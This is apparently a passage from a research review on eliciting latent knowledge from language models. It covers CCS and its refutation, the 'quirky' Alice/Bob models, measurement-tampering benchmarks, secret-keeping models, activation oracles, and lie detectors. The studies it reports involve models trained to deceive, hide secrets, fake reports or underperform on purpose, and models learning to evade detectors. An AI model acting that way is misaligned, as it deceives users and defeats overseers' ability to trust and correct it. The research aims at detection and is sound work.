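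They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use logic. The two agreed on far more questions than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Apparently, the consistency requirement had little effect, and CCS was finding the most prominent difference between the texts.

A probe trained on correct labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the relevant knowledge was present in the activations, but the search had failed to single it out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites CCS as evidence that models often have knowledge before they express it reliably. The refutation does not contradict this weaker claim.

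*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempts a repair, tracing the fault to the subtraction step. That step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final word, on the unstated assumption that the next most prominent difference is truth. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that more sophisticated consistency checks will have similar trouble. They reason that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, and that each group's beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

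### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To compare methods fairly, researchers needed models that demonstrably knew the right answer but gave a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning (further training) eight language models on each of 12 narrow datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, they were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and to say a city was in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich.

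In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method, a labelled probe that compared the "yes" and "no" versions of each question, scored 0.79, which closes about three quarters of the gap between those two probes. Without the jump in difficulty, it closed 89% of the gap.

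Alice's answers are both correct and what the model outputs, so a probe trained on them could learn to report either the truth or the model's output. When Bob's name appeared, probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe. This rule worked in these models, but nobody has shown why it should hold in others.

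CCS did worse than the labelled probes here too. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Its main attraction was that it could also train on questions nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions. It did seldom switch to reporting the model's output, which is useful.

The same study tested a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. The researchers recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose pattern was far from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. The detector did worse on tasks where the model hadn't really learned to answer differently for Bob, even though his name was still there, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the name. The method falls well short of ARC's proposal because it measures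 how unusual a pattern is without explaining the normal one.

The experimenters knew the answer to every question, including the ones described as "hard". Mallen and colleagues note that they couldn't measure progress on questions human experts can't answer, because they would have no known answers to check the probe against.

### The diamond in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run a few commands, and then the program takes three measurements, which are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, but the protector has rewritten the vault's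 code to report the right shine and description, so all three measurements look normal even though the diamond is gone.

The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to make it report whether the diamond was there. They had a *trusted* set of simple programs that contained no successful tampering, and an *untrusted* set in which tampering sometimes succeeded but nobody told the method when. Three further datasets had the same structure:

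| Dataset | What to detect | Measurements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is there | Shine, hardness, description | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI made its profit target | Three audits of its bank account | The best technique was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Signs of edits that the condition would trigger | The best technique beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
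| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | Results of test cases | No technique substantially closed the gap to the ceiling |

In each case, the upper bound was the performance of a model trained on the true labels. For the diamond dataset, the article's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to that bound.

One of the more successful techniques used failed attempts at tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping it would also detect tampering that falsified every measurement. ARC's counterexamples had included attacks without related failed attempts that could be observed. Two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, also lack strong evidence from failed attempts, which Roger and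 colleagues see as a considerable loss of realism.

On the generated stories, one simple baseline, a probe trained on trusted examples, unexpectedly did worse than guessing because it tended to score fake successes above real ones. On function correctness, the dataset closest to a real programming problem, the simple baselines did better than most of the purpose-built techniques, which surprised the researchers. The models also predicted the test results poorly on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests compared with 0.97 for the diamond's measurements. A model that can't predict the measurements may not know about the tampering either, so the failure on this dataset is not clearly a failure of elicitation.

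### Models that keep a secret

Later experiments used models trained to hide information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. They had tried the first kind earlier that year in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*.

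| Model | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints without ever using the word |
| Side constraint | A coded instruction in the prompt | Obeys the instruction without revealing it |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gives advice that fits |

The Taboo model's training data never includes the secret word, and the gender model is never told the user's gender outright. Each model has to infer its secret from examples that make sense only given that secret. To check that the models had done so, the researchers gave them new tasks that required the secret. They scored about as high as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt.

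A second, smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the baseline trials it saw only a question and the first model's reply, while in others it also received the output of an elicitation technique. Some techniques examined the first model's activations, for instance by listing the words that its middle layers seemed to be preparing. Others used only text and had the first model continue a passage that someone else had begun instead of answering as itself.

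On ordinary questions, information from the activations significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from a model without the secret mostly didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the signal came from the fine-tuning. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the continuation techniques did best, with success rates above 90% for the side-constraint and gender models. Nearly every technique failed on Taboo, apparently because the training had so strongly suppressed the secret, a single English word.

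The activation methods were weaker on direct questions because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. The secret may then be absent from the activations during the refusal, in which case no probe could find it there. This matters for ELK in general.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for these methods on Taboo. The researchers found that training on a small, narrow dataset had spread the secret throughout the model's activations, even where it was irrelevant. When they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. A planted secret can therefore be easy to find because of how it was planted. Even the corrected models learned their secrets in one round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that a secret that emerges over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the network.

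### A model that reads another model's activations

The nearest experimental counterpart to ARC's reporter is the *activation oracle*, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that training on more varied tasks consistently improved the answers, including on tasks quite unlike the training tasks. Given activations from a Taboo model, an oracle could name the secret word and describe the game.

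However, its answers are hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. It would then score as well as a true oracle while revealing only what an attentive reader of the conversation could have worked out. This resembles the ambiguity between ARC's two reporters, with the text in place of the camera image. Tests can distinguish the two kinds of oracle only if they use facts that the text doesn't reveal.

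### Knowledge that nobody planted

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models from Chinese developers that already avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, for example about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so they did not have to plant a secret. The models occasionally answer questions about these facts correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge.

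The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 for tuning and 90 for testing. For ground truth, they used more than 1,500 facts supplied by an uncensored model and checked by a second model.

Three approaches most reliably made the answers more truthful: removing the usual conversational format, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model for honesty on unrelated topics. The fine-tuning trained the model to answer honestly despite instructions to deceive, or to admit that an earlier answer had been deceptive. Its success suggests that honesty learned in training can carry over to subjects the training didn't cover. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, but none of them eliminated falsehoods.

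Asking the censored model to judge its own replies detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy and used less compute. These are encouraging results on dishonesty that no experimenter designed, but they may depend on how narrow the censorship is. The developers trained these models to avoid certain subjects, and perhaps gave them no reason to deceive anyone who asks whether a reply is accurate. The facts are also public, so people could have found out the truth without the model.

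### Detectors and unfamiliar lies

Lie detection requires less than full elicitation because the detector only has to decide whether a reply is a lie, not recover the truth. To label a reply as a lie, researchers have to establish that the model knows it is false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model has been told to deceive and gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model asserts under pressure with the beliefs it expresses when asked separately, and puts evasive answers in their own category.

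Detectors do well on lies that the experimenter has requested. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a direction in the activations distinguished models instructed to be honest from models instructed to be dishonest with more than 90% accuracy. Such figures may not carry over to lies that a model tells without instructions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports results for both kinds from the same detectors:

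| Kind of deception | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The prompt instructs the model to deceive | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| The model deceives without instructions | 0.53 to 0.72 |

One explanation is that the detector has learned to recognise an instruction to lie, or the model's compliance with it, rather than the lie itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests transfer both ways. It also finds that researchers can't necessarily prevent deception by steering the model along a direction that detects it.

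Other changes of setting also cause problems for probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data, on models that play characters with false views. One probe, trained on bare factual statements, can perform poorly when those statements are part of a conversation. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from four models, includes replies from models trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase such as a male first name, much like the models that respond to Bob. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses several settings from Liars' Bench and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words.

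A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive episodes when its false alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive episodes, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even a 2% rate may be too high for long tasks. If an honest agent took 30 turns and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 45%.

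That probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini. The probe can therefore show what GLM-4.7-Flash recognises in the transcripts, but it can't extract anything that Gemini knew and left out of them.

### Training with a detector

Developers could use a detector both to monitor a finished model and during *preference learning*, which trains a model towards the answers that judges prefer. The aim would be to stop rewarding lies that the judges miss. As the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector doesn't catch.

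The detector in that study caught about 35% of lies when set to allow no false alarms, and 99.8% when allowed to wrongly flag a quarter of honest replies. It generalised well to other data, but it relied partly on how a reply was phrased, and adversarial wording could fool it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this weakness may matter more when the detector is used in training than in an ordinary test. The low scores on uninstructed deception are a similar concern, because training with such a detector could remove the lies it recognises and leave the others.

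*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to build the honest reporter into the model by training a second persona, which has access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the main persona leaves out. The hope is that a model can interpret its own computation better than an outside decoder can. As with ARC's reporter, people can train the persona only on cases they can judge and have to trust it on the rest.

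### Liars whose beliefs someone has checked

All these tests assume that a model trained to say something false still believes the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) question that assumption in *Did you lie?*. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might keep its old belief and lie, but it might also come to believe the claim, or repeat it by reflex without believing anything. In the last two cases, a detector that reports no lie is correct, but the experiment would count it as a failure.

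The researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One test gave models that had supposedly learned the user's gender unfamiliar tasks that depended on it. In French, for example, "I was very pleased" takes a different form for a man and a woman, so a translation can show which gender the model assumes. The earlier gender models, including those of Cywiński and colleagues, were much worse at applying the secret to such tasks than the institute's own models. Cywiński's team had confirmed that their models used the secret, but on questions more like the training data.

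Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 new models that reason in text before they reply. In that reasoning, the models state what they know and decide to deny it. One writes that the user is female and that it should conceal this, then tells the user it has no information about gender. Others invent citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics.

They tested four detectors. One was a language model that judged the written reasoning. Another used the probabilities that the tested model assigned to its answers to follow-up questions. The other two were linear probes. The newer probe, Did-You-Lie, reads the tested model's activations after someone asks it whether it lied. When prompts asked the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. This trend is hopeful because ELK is mainly a worry about capable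 models.

On the trained liars, the results were much worse. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Trained liars |
|---|---|
| Judge of written reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| The two earlier detectors | 0.52 and 0.50 |

The three detectors other than the judge had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when researchers prompted the same underlying models to lie. The judge's lead is partly an artefact, because the researchers selected only models whose written reasoning revealed the lie, which excluded any model that also concealed its knowledge in its reasoning.

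The study also corrected an influential earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and others reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, fixed an error in the code that set the threshold, and found that the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

The researchers distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, and even a moderate signal helps. Under the strong hope, developers could rely on a detector for claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach of current methods.

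Better testing can't easily close that gap, because checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can verify a hidden belief only if it shows up somewhere, such as in the model's written reasoning or its behaviour on another task. The tests therefore include only models whose lying has already been detected by other means, and the detectors' success rate on models that lie without leaving such evidence is unknown.

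## Pen-and-paper counterexamples compared with experiments

A researcher who tests a lie detector on a model first has to find out what the model believes. A breaker working on paper avoids that difficulty by stipulating that the predictor knows about the theft. But a predictor like the one the breaker imagines may never exist, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### The case for starting on paper

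Most techniques for making AI safe depend on facts about neural networks that are hard to establish in advance, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out. He thinks this demanding goal could in some ways be easier to pursue. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than measuring how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also spend their time on simple or extreme cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too. A method that has survived a wide range of imagined failures also has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive.

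Christiano and colleagues claimed they could test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They also pointed out that the models of 2021 were too weak for some of the tests they cared about, and feared that the world would urgently need the answers by the time such tests became easy. The point about weak models is less persuasive now, because experimenters have models that hide what they know and write down their intention to do so.

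Christiano expected the practical work on a good algorithm to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. Even a strategy that survived every failure story would depend on quantities that only experiments can supply. Theory might show, for example, that honest training multiplies the cost by some limited factor, but not whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. For a model that costs $10 million to train, the first would add $100,000 and the second $1 billion.

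He also wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel from the start. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come, in which case only experiments would matter. Experiments might also reveal problems that nobody had thought of, or facts that make alignment easier, and he wanted to learn about either as soon as possible. Finally, the field would need teams with practice at making techniques work in real systems.

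### Cost, disputes and what remains afterwards

| Point of comparison | Counterexample on paper | Experiment on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of a cycle | Days of thought | Datasets, computing time and often a team |
| What counts as a break | One plausible case with a clearly dishonest answer | Poor results on questions whose answers the researchers know |
| Who can dispute it | Anyone who can follow the argument | Anyone who can rerun the test or reanalyse the data |
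| Stronger models | Meant to apply at any level of ability | Uncertain until someone tests them |
| What a failed idea leaves | A case that later proposals must handle | Data, methods and tests that others can reuse |

Xu usually switches between modes of theoretical work within a day or two. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues took six researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, who used three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Neither group published its hours, so the claim that pen-and-paper work is many times faster is ARC's estimate. A fast cycle is also less useful if researchers learn less from each round. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Xu concedes that theory is harder than experimental work because good real-world feedback is hard to get, though he thinks theorists can get enough to make steady progress.

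A counterexample can refute an exact claim more easily than a vague one. Xu gives the example of an algorithm that is supposed to sort any list of *n* items in fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons. For the four-item list [4, 2, 1, 3] the limit is 16, so one can probably refute the claim by counting the comparisons for that list. The claim that an algorithm is "fast enough" is much harder to refute. Experiments on elicitation more often produce degrees of success than clear refutations. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), for example, answered most questions correctly in its first tests. Its mistakes didn't refute it, and critics had to design new tests to show that it was searching for the wrong thing.

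Arguing about a counterexample needs no equipment, but the argument can turn to what is plausible, which the rules of the game can't settle. Disputes about experiments are easier to resolve. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Scott Emmons used the original study's own figures to show that a version of principal component analysis, which ignores logical consistency, was 97–98% as effective as CCS. He could therefore use the published results to question the explanation for them. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work on another probe, corrected its code, and found a lower success rate than originally reported.

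Some experimental results should hold for stronger models. Christiano observes that if a model from 2021 can do a task, later models probably can too, so an experiment can establish that honest reporting won't fail because some necessary task is too difficult. A finding that a model has not deceived anyone may not carry over, because a stronger model may have new ways to deceive. A counterexample is designed to cover stronger models, but it shows only that a failure is possible.

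Christiano and colleagues thought a practical attempt at ELK would probably use many of the ideas for which ARC had found counterexamples. For instance, when the reporter is much simpler than its predictor, they still saw promise in penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The failures also suggested what experimenters should measure.

Farquhar and colleagues think the paired "yes" and "no" texts used in CCS may remain useful for studying models, and they ran experiments that later researchers can use to check new methods. Work on methods that need no human labels has also continued. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels for recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. People can label examples of all three, however, so these results don't show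 that the algorithm works where human judgement fails.

### The case for experiments first

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS study, worries that much theoretical work on alignment is either ungrounded or intractable, and he is content to give up the worst-case standard. Trained networks often have useful structure that nobody designed, and he suspects a solution may have to exploit it. In a famous example from models that represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A builder who must handle every conceivable predictor can't rely on regularities like this.

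One objection to starting with pen-and-paper counterexamples is that the failures they describe may never happen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many optimists about alignment expect training on easy questions, or some other practical method, to produce honest answers to hard ones. On this view, mismatched concepts will never cause problems. ARC replies that theory is useful even if the optimists are right, because it identifies warning signs and provides alternatives that developers can try quickly if the usual methods start to fail.

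Christiano also defends using unrealistically simple predictors. A larger and messier network is more likely to contain *some* part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in *every* part. He has seen no alignment scheme that needs complexity to work. His argument applies to people who hope messiness will help, but Burns is hoping for tidy structure, and experiments are needed to find out whether large networks have enough of it.

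Commenters on *My research methodology* argued over a related analogy to bridges while discussing whether AI systems will turn against people by default. One said that most possible bridge designs would collapse immediately, yet a person could consistently win money by betting that new bridges will stand. Another replied that this works only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI. A third asked whether bridges had often fallen down for thousands of years before people had seen enough designs fail to develop exact models. The third comment is a good argument for experiments, as long as people can survive the early failures.

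The worst-case goal may also be unattainable. Christiano reports that many people think his task is impossible, and feasibility is one of his biggest concerns. He replies in part that the problem seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. He also notes that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so alignment might rely on such algorithms too.

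If the task proves too hard, he expects to learn something from the attempt. He compares it to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Theorists have not answered it, but they have learned a good deal about why an answer is hard to prove. These are reasons to try, but they are not evidence that the attempt will succeed. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports the sceptics for strategies that judge a model only by its answers.

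Another worry is that theorists will work on the wrong difficulty. Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is too loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern, and expect many questions in alignment theory to prove subtly misposed. They reply that their own game is different because they work only with ideas they believe they can make precise, and try to learn from it when they fail. They can also trace each counterexample to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly takes power from humanity.

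A precise counterexample helps researchers agree on whether a proposal fails, but it doesn't show whether real models will have that particular problem. ARC's counterexamples assume that the model knows its answer is wrong. For Cooney and colleagues, establishing this about a trained model became one of the main obstacles, and experimenters had little help from the theory.

The opposite criticism is that experiments on present models mislead researchers about later ones. Burns recognises this danger, and guesses that current models represent roughly what a person would call true, while a much stronger model might separately represent what it believes itself. A method that succeeds today by finding the human view could then fail later because it still finds that view instead of the model's own. In a written exchange with Christiano in December 2022, a critic from the AI company Conjecture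 gave another example. A model that can keep notes on the internet may store information outside its weights, where tools tested in the laboratory won't find it.

Burns's answer is to prefer methods that use no human labels, since they have no obvious reason to work worse on questions that people can't answer. But CCS used no labels and still went wrong on questions that people could answer. Christiano defended experiments in the exchange with Conjecture, arguing that researchers can test the abilities a method depends on in models that aren't yet dangerous. They can also look for methods with no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. This is sensible advice, but deciding whether a method has such a reason takes the kind of argument that ARC practises on paper.

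### A consistency test on paper and in practice

The 2021 report and the later experiments both examined whether consistent answers have to be honest ones. In the report, the breaker's answer to a penalty on inconsistency was a reporter that plays what ARC calls the "look consistent game". Christiano and colleagues split the problem into two questions:

1. Can a dishonest reporter pass the checks at all?
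2. If so, can it do this with less computation than honest reporting would take?

ARC suspected that some dishonest reporter could always pass the consistency checks. If none could, consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, but people often have several consistent stories to choose from and pick one by other standards, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. ARC was less sure how much effort passing the checks would take. It argued only that this depends mostly on how people reason, so the effort might not grow with the size of the predictor.

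Farquhar and colleagues gave a definite answer to the first question for CCS. However, CCS matches ARC's case only in principle. The CCS test is much narrower than ARC's, since it only compares a statement with its negation. CCS also learns without labels, while ARC's reporter learns from labelled questions as well.

Farquhar and colleagues did the most general part of the refutation on paper because no experiment could cover every possible feature. Like ARC's counterexample, their proof did not establish whether training would find a bad solution. The experiments showed that training often did.

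The experiments also showed how simple a cheating reporter could be. ARC had imagined one that works out how to satisfy a human checker, but the CCS probe was a linear classifier that picked up whatever stood out most in the activations. How much a feature had to stand out varied between models, which no one could have worked out from the loss function. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only after Alice, the character in the prompt, had stated her opinion several times.

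It is harder to tell whether ARC's argument guided the experiments. The article's main text cites the 2021 report for the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but doesn't credit it with the counterexample about consistency. Farquhar and colleagues present their first experiment as a test motivated by their own theorems. They compare their result to a 2019 finding about *disentangled representations*, which separate the factors behind a set of data. Learning without labels apparently can't identify those factors either.

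There are still signs of influence. Two members of the team had worked on ELK, and the team thanked Christiano, among others, for comments or conversations. When CCS appeared, Burns had warned that a search for truth in a stronger model might instead find "what a human would say", which is ARC's worry about the human simulator. He hoped that a model would represent only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because they expected a model to represent the beliefs of many groups. ARC's general worry was part of the debate, but there is no direct evidence that its specific counterexample led to the experiments.

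The criticism of CCS also allows a rough comparison of how quickly arguments and experiments find problems. Burns and colleagues released their study on December 7, 2022. Before the end of that month, a critic named Huben suggested in a forum post that a model's ability to play different characters could give it many truth-like features. Among the works that Farquhar and colleagues discuss, the first to test CCS directly dates from March 2023, and their own proof and experiments followed about a year after the original study. The argument on paper came months before these tests, as ARC would have expected, but it was only a hypothesis until the later work showed that the problem was real.

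### Failures that experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues also found a problem that no one would have expected, in that form, from ARC's counterexample or their own theorems. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to make models repeat common misconceptions, and tried three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. The first asked whether an answer was true or false. The second told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions but attributed them to a "Professor Smith".

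For the largest model, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, especially for the two simpler methods tested alongside CCS. The differences were less systematic in other models. The correct answers were the same under every prompt, so a method that detected a model's knowledge shouldn't have needed an instruction to take the questions literally. Someone who didn't already know the answers would have no principled way to choose the best prompt.

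A breaker could say that the 2021 report had covered this in general terms, because it showed that training may produce either of two reporters with the same loss. Something other than the loss must then determine which one results, but the argument doesn't show that the wording of an instruction could. Under the worst-case standard, a breaker needs only one bad reporter to defeat the proposal and so has no reason to look for this factor, but a developer who wants to use the method needs to know what makes it fail.

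The close agreement between CCS and principal component analysis is another example. Xu warns theorists that a complicated machine-learning algorithm often does well only because it behaves like a simple one, such as linear regression. This broadly describes what happened to CCS, but ARC's game isn't designed to discover it, because the game tests whether a strategy can fail, not whether its complicated parts contribute anything when it succeeds.

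Experiments can also reveal their own faults. Cywiński and colleagues found that narrow training had made their models' secrets unrealistically easy to detect. Nobody playing the game on paper would have noticed this, because the breaker decides how the imaginary model stores its knowledge.

### Who gets the credit

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted the study by Burns and colleagues as a poster. The refutation is also a titled article with named authors, so later researchers can cite its theorems and build on its tests. Both count as publications in applications for academic jobs or research grants.

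Pen-and-paper work can also earn formal credit. Farquhar and colleagues cite forum posts by Huben, Emmons and others, along with the 2021 ELK report, which ARC released as an online document. An argument evidently does not need to be published in a journal or at a conference to be cited, but it helps if it has its own title and author.

Counterexamples in comment threads usually have no title. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prizes, one reader posted two rough proposals that ARC believed its existing counterexamples already covered, so that ARC could explain publicly why they didn't qualify. Such explanations can save other people weeks of work, but they are hard to find and awkward to cite. When ARC named its first winners, it credited them only for their proposals.

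This gives a researcher who needs publications a reason to prefer experiments, regardless of which method would teach the field more. One remedy is to turn informal arguments into papers, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did with its work on heuristic arguments in a paper on formalising the presumption of independence. The form of an argument can greatly affect the credit it gets. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues deserves credit of its own because it is more exact than the similar argument about a barrel of random programs in ARC's contest thread, and it rests on stated assumptions. But anyone who wants to acknowledge the earlier argument has only a comment to cite.
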